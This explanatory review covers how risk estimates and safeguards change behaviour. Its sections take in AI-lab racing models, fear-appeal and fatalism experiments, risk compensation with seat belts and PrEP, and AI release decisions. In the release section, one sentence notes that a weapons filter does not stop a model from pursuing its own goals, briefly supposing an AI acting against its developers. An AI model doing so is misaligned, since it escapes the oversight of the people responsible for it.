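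An engineering advance that cuts the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16% can therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states switch from waiting, or from accepting a 5% risk, to accepting a 16% risk. Further improvements reduce the total danger, since the states are already as reckless as they can be. This effect is less of a concern between bitter enemies, who would deploy the powerful version anyway.

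The same thresholds apply to states' estimates of the risk. States that wrongly thought it was 21% would deploy on learning that it was 16%, and states that had made the opposite mistake would hold back on learning the true risk. Correcting an underestimate produces caution here only if the new estimate crosses a threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, apply similar reasoning to pacing, the deliberate slowing of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 to 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the safety level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. Each firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

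If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that speeds up alone gains more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival does not cancel part of the benefit. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with these two numbers. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard rate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The firms race, and no stable pattern of behavior keeps them pacing forever |
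| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing can sustain itself |
| Above 1 | Pacing can sustain itself, and unconditional racing cannot |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither wants to slow down alone against a rival that will race regardless. Above the upper limit, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing for a while even against such a rival. An accurate high estimate can thus stop a race between firms that care only about their own profits. If they also cared about harm to others, they would pace at lower hazards.

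However, the firms may race on even when the hazard is high if capabilities are already far above the safety level. A pause doesn't remove the danger from existing systems, so the firms would have to live with it, while forgoing growth, until safety caught up. This resembles rational fatalism. A warning that would have produced caution early on may therefore come too late.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a less hopeful result. In its model, firms race to build AI with general human-level abilities when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

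### Seeing a rival slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals tends to be harmful partly because teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms keep watching each other, and the threat of a renewed race deters cheating. Secrecy weakens this threat because a firm that can hide its progress for a time *L* can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival reacts. Pacing survives any delay at high hazards, but when the hazard is in the middle range and never rises above that range's upper limit, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models.

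Trust matters as well as visibility. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Each firm also suspects that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study a case in which two rational firms would each prefer to stop immediately if the other did. With too little trust, they still race until disaster, which is certain to come eventually. With moderate trust, they could either stop immediately or race endlessly. With high trust, they are unlikely to race forever.

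Both firms know the hazard precisely throughout, so a better estimate of it would not save them. They need evidence about each other, but a modest improvement in monitoring can make things worse at moderate levels of trust. When detection is faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so both may wait and the outcome in which they stop together is lost. A larger improvement makes that outcome possible again.

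### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between unilateral and joint restraint. In the model, three labs divide their computing power between research on more capable AI, safety research and customers. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

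| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab holds back | 0.06%; rivals 35% | Varies by lab | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the top row are inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the 50% research share. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that racing labs choose that share. Gan also assumes how fast computing power grows and how large the prize is, and fits the productivity of safety research to another of the forecasters' judgments. The 69 months and the figures for one lab's restraint are results of the model, but they depend on these assumptions.

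In the model, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.0025 of the racing lab's threshold, and another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard. The remaining 0.075 comes from the prize, which a lab can win by being early, although hurrying doesn't make it any larger for the labs as a group.

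If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs also put more into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan therefore doesn't expect the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to slow the race.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% risk for racing labs, which a common rule would cut to 3.8%, so the case for a rule does not depend on the most alarming estimate. The comparison is little help in predicting how labs would respond to a lower or higher estimate, because Gan adjusts the strength of competition in each case so that labs still devote half their computing power to research.

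One lab's restraint achieves only 27% of what the common rule does, but it still lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. The replacement argument fails in this model because the labs' dangers add up. A lab that holds back removes most of its own contribution to the risk, and its rivals slow down somewhat instead of filling the gap. But the lab gives up most of its chance at the prize, while its rivals share in the added safety.

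## Experiments on what people do when told a risk is higher or lower

The models above assume that people respond to a risk estimate by working out which choice is best for them. Psychologists and economists have run hundreds of experiments on how people actually respond, most of them about health. These experiments show how much people's behavior changes when their beliefs about a danger change, and when it changes in an unexpected direction, though none of them involved deciding whether to release an AI system.

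### The average effect of raising risk beliefs

*Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) pooled experiments that made one group of people take a danger more seriously than another group did. On average, the group with the heightened sense of risk scored 0.31 standard deviations higher (*d* = 0.31) on intentions across 217 comparisons, and 0.23 higher on behavior across 93. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.23 means that the average person with the heightened sense of risk acted more cautiously than 59% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

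People who come to see a danger as greater tend to act more carefully, but only slightly. Telling people about a danger probably has less effect, because Sheeran and colleagues left out experiments that failed to raise people's sense of risk. That sense included how likely people thought the harm was, how severe they thought it would be, how afraid they were, and what emotions they expected to feel later. A higher perceived likelihood had more effect when fear or perceived severity rose with it.

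Fear appeals are messages that describe a danger to persuade people to take a recommended precaution. Some health campaigners rely on them, while others think they backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found an average effect of 0.29 on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behavior. The average effect was not reliably negative for any kind of message, precaution or audience examined. The paper also did not find that very frightening messages worked better or worse than moderately frightening ones. The estimated difference was −0.05, but with only 21 samples, it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24.

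These averages are evidence against the idea that alarming people usually makes them give up. They do not rule out that it makes some people give up, because the average response can be good even if a small group reacts badly.

### Threat and efficacy

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, the best-known account of when frightening warnings fail. According to the model, a family warned that their house may flood first judges the threat, meaning how likely a flood is and how much damage it would do. If the threat seems small, they ignore the warning. If it seems serious, they judge their efficacy, meaning whether sandbags would keep the water out and whether they could get them in place in time. If they think both are true, they deal with the danger by protecting the house. Otherwise they deal with their fear instead, by denying that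 a flood will come, avoiding the news or dismissing the warning as manipulation.

Witte's frightened family stops thinking about the estimate because it is unpleasant, even if a precaution would work. They end up doing as little as a rational fatalist, who has worked out that a precaution would achieve little.

The pooled experiments support the part of the model that says efficacy makes threats more persuasive:

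| Source | Outcome | Effect of raising the sense of threat | Effect when efficacy is raised or mentioned too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran and colleagues | Intentions | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | Behavior | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions and behavior combined | 0.21 | 0.43 |

The threat figures in the first two rows are averages over all the experiments, including those that also raised efficacy. The 0.21 in the last row comes only from messages without a statement about efficacy, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.29. On average, then, a threat without reassurance about efficacy works less well but still has a positive effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that the evidence contradicts the stronger claim that such messages do harm, although they note that an earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) found negative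 effects.

The gap between 0.21 and 0.43 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the messages with and without efficacy statements mostly came from different experiments on different subjects. A few researchers varied efficacy within a single experiment, with mixed results. In Wong and Cappella's study of smokers, listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues, a threatening message had an effect of −0.01 on intentions to quit when efficacy was low and 0.81 when it was high. Smalec and Klingle found an even larger difference when they urged people with bulimia to seek help (−0.60 versus 1.40), but each figure is based on 22 people. Wurtele and Maddux found almost no difference when they promoted exercise. Their threatening message had an effect of 1.42 without any efficacy message and 1.22 with a full one.

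Leaving out a sentence about efficacy doesn't make people helpless, either, since most smokers already know that quitting would help them. Fear appeals always recommend a precaution, so these experiments provide little evidence about people who hear of a danger but of nothing they can do about it, such as someone who reads only that an expert's P(doom) is 20%. Witte's prediction that such people will respond with denial or avoidance remains largely untested.

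Some indirect evidence suggests that people defend themselves against unwelcome risk information. Epton, Harris and colleagues report in *The Impact of Self-Affirmation on Health-Behavior Change* that people appear to resist such information less if they first reflect on values or relationships that matter to them. This reflection should make no difference if people rejected warnings only because they found the evidence weak.

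### Personal risk estimates in medicine

Fear appeals are written to persuade. Telling patients their individual probability of disease is closer to what advocates of calibration have in mind, and researchers have tested this in many trials. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 18 studies in which adults received disease risk estimates based on their DNA. People could reduce their risk of all the diseases studied by changing their behavior, but the estimates barely changed what they did.

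Another review, *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders on motivation*, found no evidence that genetic estimates improved diet or exercise. It cites pooled effects from an updated Cochrane review of 0.12 for diet (confidence interval about zero to 0.24) and −0.03 for physical activity (−0.14 to 0.07). French, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?*, examined existing systematic reviews of all kinds of personal risk estimates, not only genetic ones, and found little effect on smoking, physical activity, diet or drinking.

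Risk estimates do little to change behavior, even though a heightened sense of risk has an effect of 0.23. One likely reason is that many patients' beliefs hardly moved, or moved down because they had overestimated their risk. Another is that diet and exercise take effort every day. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended something people need to do only once, such as getting a vaccination, and 0.21 when they recommended something people must keep doing. Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues (2026) report a success with a one-time action in *Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination*. Correcting people's misjudgments of how well protected they were made them more willing to get vaccinated.

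Delaying the release of an AI model can be a single decision, like getting vaccinated, but the pressure to give in returns every week, as it does with a diet. The medical trials are therefore a reason to expect a risk estimate alone to have little effect, though they are weaker evidence about executives than about patients.

### COVID-19: an experiment with "two" and "five"

Akesson and colleagues ran their experiment on fatalism about COVID-19 online from March 26 to 29, 2020, just after Britain had gone into lockdown. They recruited 3,610 people, 1,859 in the United States and 1,751 in Britain, and asked how many others a contagious person would infect on average. The participants' average answer was 28, while experts' estimates at the time ranged from 1 to 6. Participants also put the share of infected people who die at about 11%, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention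 estimated 1.8% to 3.4%.

The experiment randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read that studies showed each infected person would infect two others, another read the same message with "five" instead of "two", and a control group read neither. Both messages were true, because published studies gave different estimates. Afterwards, participants' average estimate of how many people each infected person would infect was about 21 among those who read "two", 26 among those who read "five", and 29 in the control group. Many people ignored or misunderstood the message, and around half of those who read one still gave an answer above six.

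The main comparison is between the "two" and "five" groups. It leaves out the control group because reading about infectiousness might itself make people think harder about the virus, and both of these groups read about it. Participants then rated how likely they were to take three precautions over the next week, and in two months' time if the outbreak continued. The table counts those who answered "likely" or "extremely likely".

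| Precaution | When | Group that read "two" | Difference in group that read "five" | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid meeting people at high risk | Next week | 93.2% | −2.3 points | Yes |
| Avoid meeting people at high risk | In two months | 93.7% | −2.6 points | Yes |
| Wash hands frequently | Next week | 98.1% | −0.6 points | No |
| Wash hands frequently | In two months | 98.4% | −1.3 points | Yes |
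| Work from home | Next week | 46.5% | −2.8 points | No |
| Work from home | In two months | 46.6% | −1.9 points | No |

Reading "five" instead of "two" raised the average belief by about 5.1 infections. Dividing the differences in the table by 5.1 gives the effect of each extra infection people believed in. Each extra infection made people about 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid those at high risk, and 0.26 points less likely to say they would wash their hands frequently in two months. Each also lowered the share who felt optimistic about their future by about one point. The results hardly changed when Akesson and colleagues dropped people who answered 100, or those who rushed through the survey.

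All six differences point toward fatalism, but they are small, three of them could easily be chance, and the experiment measured only what people said they would do. Akesson and colleagues estimate that lowering the average American's belief by eight infections would prevent at least $3.7 billion worth of deaths through handwashing alone. That figure assumes people would wash their hands as often as they said they would. Sheeran and colleagues found that behavior changes less than intentions do, so the true benefit would probably be smaller.

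The reason for the effect is also uncertain. In Akesson and colleagues' model of rational fatalism, if a higher infection rate adds equally to the risk of staying in and the extra risk of going out, only people who think they have at least a 75% chance of catching the virus if they socialize should become fatalistic. The effect should then be concentrated among people with very high estimates. Akesson and colleagues compared the effects among people who started with low, middling and high estimates. Nearly all the effects were negative, but the groups were too small for reliable results. As another explanation, Akesson and colleagues suggest that people who thought the virus would infect nearly everyone saw less value to society in trying to slow it.

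### HIV in Malawi

Kerwin measured what people reported doing instead of what they intended to do. The trial began in August 2012 in 70 villages in southern Malawi. Interviewers surveyed 1,503 adults, and 1,292 of them again one to four months later. In half of the villages, interviewers explained that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year. This amounts to roughly one chance in 1,000 each time they have sex.

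Most people believed the danger was far greater. In the villages that did not receive the information, the average estimate was 91% for a year and 74% for a single act. The median person thought infection from a single act was practically certain, overstating the risk by a factor of nearly a thousand. The information lowered both average estimates by nearly 40 percentage points, but people still overestimated the risk.

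On average, they responded by having about 11% more sex, which is ordinary risk compensation. Kerwin then divided people into ten equal groups by how dangerous they had originally thought unprotected sex with an attractive local person was. Sexual activity rose by an average of 15% in the lower nine groups but fell by 49% in the top group. People in the top group had apparently thought they were bound to catch HIV, or already had it, and took more care once they learned they might still avoid it. They also became 25 percentage points more likely to say they had taken an HIV test.

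The top group contained only 112 people. Among those who received the information, the average number of sex acts in the previous week fell from 1.72 to 0.93. Among those who did not, it rose from 1.91 to 2.59, and this unexplained increase accounts for nearly half of the difference between the two changes. All these figures are self-reported, and respondents who had just learned about HIV may have reported differently.

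The results only partly fit Kerwin's theory. As it predicts, the drop was larger among people who had been more sexually active before the trial, and so had more past exposures to worry about. But fatalism appeared only when people put the risk above about 80%, which is higher than the theory suggests. This may be because people imagine a threshold of exposure beyond which infection is certain, rather than adding up small risks. The pattern also came from differences in how common people thought HIV was, not in how easily they thought it spread, although the information was about how it spread. Kerwin points out that nearly half the sample thought a single exposure was certain to infect them, which left little variation in that belief to study.

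Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways can usually find a group that responds differently from the rest. The AEA RCT Registry's *Testing for Fatalism in Responses to HIV Risk Information* (2020) shows that Kerwin registered the trial eight years after it began, so the registration cannot prove that this comparison was planned in advance. However, Kerwin had used the same measures of risk and sexual activity in a 2012 paper, and the result remains significant after correcting for tests of ten groups.

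Kerwin also cites a study by Gong (2015) that supports the same mechanism. People who had thought they probably had HIV reduced their risky sexual behavior by 59% after testing negative, because they learned that they could still avoid infection.

Other evidence from Malawi shows ordinary risk compensation with no sign of fatalism. In *Learning from Others' HIV Testing*, Thornton and Godlonton studied an experiment that randomly offered people incentives to learn their HIV test results. As more people in a community learned their results, their neighbors came to believe that AIDS caused fewer deaths. Condom use then fell significantly, though people did not have significantly more partners.

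### Why cautious people may choose exposure

*Rather doomed than uncertain* (Matthies and Toxvaerd, 2022) shows that disliking risk can make people more fatalistic about a disease they may carry without symptoms. When the disease is common, people who dislike risk may choose exposure because it settles the outcome, which protecting themselves would leave uncertain.

Suppose staying healthy is worth $100 to someone and being infected is worth $36. If they go out, they are certain to be infected but get $12 of enjoyment, for a total of $48. If they stay in, they still have an 80% chance of infection, so staying in is worth $48.80 on average. A person who cares only about the average stays in. Suppose instead that the person dislikes risk, so their satisfaction from a sum is its square root. Staying in then gives them an average satisfaction of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, while going out gives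 them about 6.9, so they go out.

Matthies and Toxvaerd ran a laboratory experiment whose results were consistent with this prediction. If staying in leaves only a 20% chance of infection, both people in the example strongly prefer to stay in. A dislike of risk leads people to protect themselves when protection makes a good outcome likely, but it can discourage protection when a bad outcome is likely either way.

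### Where a lower estimate increases caution

Correcting an exaggerated risk can make people more careful, depending on what they believed before. Akesson and colleagues found that people told the lower figure intended to take slightly more precautions on average. In Malawi, the more accurate figure made roughly one person in ten more careful and most of the others slightly less careful. Overall sexual activity rose, so a health official who wanted only to reduce it would have had reason not to correct most villagers' beliefs.

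The case for correcting people's beliefs about the risk is stronger if the fatalistic minority causes much of the spread of HIV. A small number of people with many partners can account for most of the spread, and Kerwin thinks the fatalistic group might overlap with them, although the evidence on this is mixed. If they do overlap, the benefit of making a tenth of the population more careful might outweigh the harm from everyone else taking slightly more risks.

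Most published estimates of AI catastrophe risk are far below the roughly 80% at which Kerwin saw fatalism. An executive whose estimate rises from 0.1% to 5% is still far from thinking disaster is inevitable, so the pooled experiments are the better guide, and they suggest a modest increase in caution. The 80% threshold is uncertain, though, because it comes from 112 people thinking about a different danger, and people can feel powerless at much lower odds.

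Lowering people's estimate of the risk is more likely to make them more cautious if they are nearly sure of disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 99% and has stopped working on safety resembles the people in Malawi who thought they were doomed. Evidence that the risk is actually 30% could give that person a reason to resume the work.

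## Risk compensation after safety improves

The villagers in Malawi took more risks after their estimate of the danger fell, although sex had not become any safer for them. Most research on risk compensation covers a different case, in which a seat belt or a drug lowers the danger and people respond by taking more chances. AI companies can face either case, because a safety team may make a model less dangerous or find that it was already less dangerous than the company thought.

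### The arithmetic of offset

Suppose that a safeguard halves the harm from each risky act and that people then perform the act 40% more often. Total harm becomes 0.5 × 1.4, or 0.7 of its old level, so it falls by 30% instead of 50%. The extra activity has used up 20 of the 50 points, an offset of 40%. In general, if the safeguard removes a share *s* of the harm per act and activity rises by a share *a*, the offset is

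*a*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The offset exceeds 100%, and total harm ends up higher than before, if *a* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*).

| Reduction in harm per act | Rise in activity that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 38% | 61% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 66% | 194% |
| 90% | 900% |

Extra risk-taking cancels out weak safeguards most easily, especially if people think the safeguards are strong. Someone who mistakes a 10% reduction in risk for a 90% reduction can end up in more danger than before by becoming only slightly bolder.

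A safeguard can reduce total deaths and still leave the people it does not protect worse off, if those it does protect take more risks. In the years covered by *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003), about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people, such as pedestrians and cyclists, died on American roads each year. If belts halved an occupant's chance of dying in a crash and crashes rose by 40%, occupant deaths would fall to 24,500 and other deaths would rise to 7,000. Total deaths would fall unless crashes rose by at least 78%, but any increase in crashes would put pedestrians and cyclists in more danger.

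### Cars and seat belts

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that when the United States required carmakers to install safety devices, accidents became less harmful to drivers, who therefore took more risks. Engineering studies implied that 20% more people would have died each year without the devices. Peltzman estimated that the rules had not reduced total deaths, because more pedestrians died, offsetting the lives saved among occupants. He attributed this only partly to risk compensation, since he also thought buyers would have demanded safer cars without any rules.

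Other economists soon disputed the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the benefits of the devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's model to richer data and found little or none. However, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests of car safety policies had found compensation. Those tests used aggregate data, which cannot show whether the people who gained protection were those who drove less carefully.

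Cohen and Einav showed how such data can mislead. They followed the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, while seat belt laws were spreading. Belts do not protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belted drivers become careless, more of these people should die. The answer depended on the comparison:

| Comparison | Change in deaths outside cars for each 1% rise in belt use |
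|---|---|
| All states and years together | +0.158% |
| Each state with itself over time | −0.119% |
| Only the changes in belt use that laws brought about | −0.042% |

Belt use and deaths could rise together in the first row even without compensation, because drivers are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. The last row avoids this problem and shows no significant effect, but its 95% confidence interval, about −0.28% to +0.20%, is wide enough to allow for modest compensation.

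*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and most estimates showed no increase in other deaths. But when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates linked a switch from a weaker law to a stronger one with more deaths outside cars.

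Racing drivers seem to compensate much more than ordinary motorists. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same on average. Racing drivers have more to gain from taking a corner faster, since it may win them the race rather than save a few seconds on a commute.

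### Bicycle helmets

Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets make cyclists reckless, as opponents of helmet laws often argue. Eighteen did not support the claim, three gave mixed results and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from the same laboratory. One found that motorists left less room when overtaking a cyclist who wore a helmet, which is a change in the motorists' behavior rather than the cyclist's. The other measured risk-taking by having people inflate a balloon on a computer screen.

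The count of 18 to two overstates the evidence. Many of the studies compared people who wear helmets with people who don't, and found, for example, that the wearers were less likely to drink before cycling. But careful people may be more likely to buy helmets. Only three studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one, people used to wearing a helmet rode more slowly without it, while people not used to one rode the same either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues do not count this as compensation, because slowing down after taking a helmet off does not prove that putting one on makes people speed up. That seems too strict, because cyclists who sped up years ago, when they first bought a helmet, would show it only by slowing down without one.

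### HIV prevention

HIV prevention trials can assign protection at random, so careful people are no more likely to receive it, but participants in a placebo trial do not know whether they are protected. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) examined a placebo-controlled trial of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a daily pill that prevents HIV infection, in 2,499 gay men and transgender women. It compared participants who believed they were taking the drug with those who believed they were taking the placebo. The first group was no more likely to start having receptive sex without condoms (risk ratio 0.9, confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). But about 65% of participants said they did not know which pill they had, and all participants received monthly counseling on reducing risk.

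In an English trial, McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, gave 544 men PrEP either immediately or after a year's wait, and the men knew what they were taking. After a year, 21% of the men who had started immediately reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of those still waiting. This suggests that a minority took more risks because they felt protected, though about a quarter of the men did not return the questionnaire. The two groups had similar rates of other sexually transmitted infections once McCormack and colleagues allowed for more frequent testing among the men who started immediately.

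HIV infections were 86% lower in the group that started the pills immediately. That figure includes the effect of any change in behavior, so risk compensation had not offset much of the protection. The three men in that group who caught HIV had apparently either caught it before starting the pills or stopped taking them.

The difference between the two trials recurs across the literature. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes two reviews. One, of 18 studies, mostly randomized trials, found no link between PrEP and riskier sex. The other covered 16 studies in which gay and bisexual men knew they were taking PrEP, and most of those studies found more sex without condoms. Studies that compare users with non-users can greatly exaggerate the effect, because men at high risk are more likely to seek PrEP and clinics test them more often. *Sexually transmitted infections and HIV in the era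 of antiretroviral treatment* cites a pooled analysis in which PrEP users had 25 times the gonorrhea rate of other men. Another pooled analysis estimated that PrEP raised the odds of other infections by 24%, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 54%.

Behavior also changed outside trials. *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Holt, Lea and colleagues, 2018) found that the share of gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney who always used condoms with casual partners fell from 46% in 2013 to 31% in 2017 as PrEP spread. Sex without condoms did not become more common among men without HIV who were not taking PrEP. The HIV news service aidsmap reports that about 70% of men remained protected in some way, and that HIV diagnoses did not rise.

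PrEP does not always lead to riskier sex, even when people know they are taking it. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation* followed 1,013 people in Kenya and Uganda whose partners had HIV. The share of couples having sex without condoms fell from 65% to 32% in the month after they started PrEP. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may reflect the advice and attention participants received.

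Male circumcision protects less than PrEP does, so compensation could cancel its benefit more easily. According to *Male circumcision for prevention of heterosexual acquisition of HIV in men*, it lowers men's risk of catching HIV from women by 38% to 66%, so exposure would have to rise by at least 61% to cancel the benefit. No rise near that size has appeared. *Association between medical male circumcision and HIV risk compensation among heterosexual men* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) pooled 27 studies of 99,292 men. Circumcised men had slightly lower odds of sex without condoms (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.05) and about the same odds of having several partners (1.02, 0.88 to 1.18). Results varied widely between studies, and circumcision programs usually include advice about safe sex, which may hide some compensation.

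### When people compensate

People respond to a safeguard only if they notice it, which is one reason placebo trials find so little risk compensation. They must also gain something from taking more risk, such as a faster lap or more enjoyable sex. Finally, the danger must have been holding them back, which usually means that they bear it themselves. A driver who never worried about pedestrians will not drive faster because a new bumper would injure them less.

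How careful people are can depend on what they believe about a safeguard, as well as on what it does. *Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV* (Maughan-Brown and Venkataramani, 2012) surveyed young adults in Cape Town. Nearly all the men in the sample were already circumcised. Of the women who had heard that circumcision protects men, 39% usually or always used condoms with their latest partner, compared with 51% of the women who had not. Men who had heard it were, if anything, more careful. The women were relying on a safeguard that protected their partners and may have done nothing for them directly. The survey did not assign the information at random, but the two groups of women were similar in age, education and the other characteristics measured. A field experiment in Malawi that did assign it at random found that uncircumcised men became more careful and circumcised men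 did not change their behavior.

### When only the estimate falls

A safeguard reduces harm unless people take enough extra risk to cancel its effect. A lower risk estimate reduces no harm by itself (*s* is zero in the formula), so any extra activity it encourages adds to total harm. Correcting the estimate can still be worthwhile, because people who give up something valuable because they exaggerate a danger are better off knowing the truth, even if total harm rises. The case for doing so is weaker when others bear the harm or when the new estimate is wrong.

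Suppose an AI company will not release a model if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at above 2%. Its first estimate is 4%, but a new evaluation lowers this to 1%, and the company releases the model. If the new estimate is right, the release adds one percentage point of risk in return for whatever benefits the model brings. If the evaluation missed a flaw and the first estimate was right, the release adds four percentage points of risk for the same benefits.

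Now suppose the company instead adds a safeguard that really cuts the risk from 4% to 1%, and then releases the model. The safeguard removes three percentage points of risk if the company would have released the model anyway, and adds one if the company would have withheld it, assuming an unreleased model is harmless. It therefore raises the expected risk only if the chance that the company would have withheld the model was above 75%.

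Executives notice evaluations because they commission them, and a release can be very profitable. But a company suffers only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so fear of that harm may not have been restraining it much. Its own rules may restrain it more, and under those rules it can respond to safety improvements by taking more risk, even if nobody feels safer. Cohen and Einav mention the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory that drivers adjust their driving to stay at a fixed target level of risk. Drivers do not seem to behave this way, but a company with a fixed limit might. If it accepts a 1% risk per model and its safety team halves the risk at every level of capability, it can build more powerful models until the risk is 1% again. If the new methods also let it release ten models instead of five, the total risk rises from 4.9% to 9.6%.

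### Safeguards and the release of AI models

Several AI companies have made safeguards a condition of release. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required extra protections before it released any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, and released it that May with the protections, including filters that block dangerous answers. OpenAI made a similar decision about the biological risks of ChatGPT agent two months later. Reassuring experience can also lead a company to release a model. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far" from smaller versions.

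These three cases are the closest AI has to risk compensation, but they are weak evidence for it. GPT-2 is the only one that a company publicly withheld before releasing, and OpenAI had planned from the start to release it in stages. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can tell whether the companies would have delayed the 2025 models, weakened them or changed their own policies if the safeguards had not been ready. There is no AI equivalent of the seat belt studies. Such a study would need to compare what companies released, and how much freedom they gave their models, with and without a given safeguard.

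Such a release would not necessarily be reckless. Engineers have long observed that drivers use better brakes to go faster. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an early argument that a driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin. Allowing faster driving is one purpose of good brakes, just as PrEP lets people have sex without condoms at little risk of HIV. A company that builds a filter so that it can sell a useful model is likewise using the filter as intended, provided it has tested how well the filter works and the remaining risk is within a limit it set beforehand. It becomes reckless if it assumes protection it has not measured, or relaxes the limit once the model is ready to sell.

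A developer can also mistakenly assume that a safeguard reduces dangers it does not address. PrEP protects against HIV but does not prevent gonorrhea. Similarly, a filter that blocks weapons advice does not stop a model from pursuing its own goals. If the developer releases the model only because it has the filter, the filter reduces the first danger but exposes the public to the second.

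## Laboratory games: shared disasters and technology races

An AI company that holds back may still suffer a catastrophe that a rival causes, so its choice depends partly on what it expects the rival to do. Economists and psychologists study such choices with games in which players can lose real money. Most of these games simulate climate change, but one from 2026 simulates a race to develop a new technology.

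### A disaster that everyone shares

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the best-known game of this kind in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players get €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The target is €120, so a fair share is €20 per player. If the account reaches the target, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose all their savings with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Players know this probability from the start.

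| Probability of loss if the group falls short | Groups that reached €120 | Average kept if everyone pays €20 | Average kept if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

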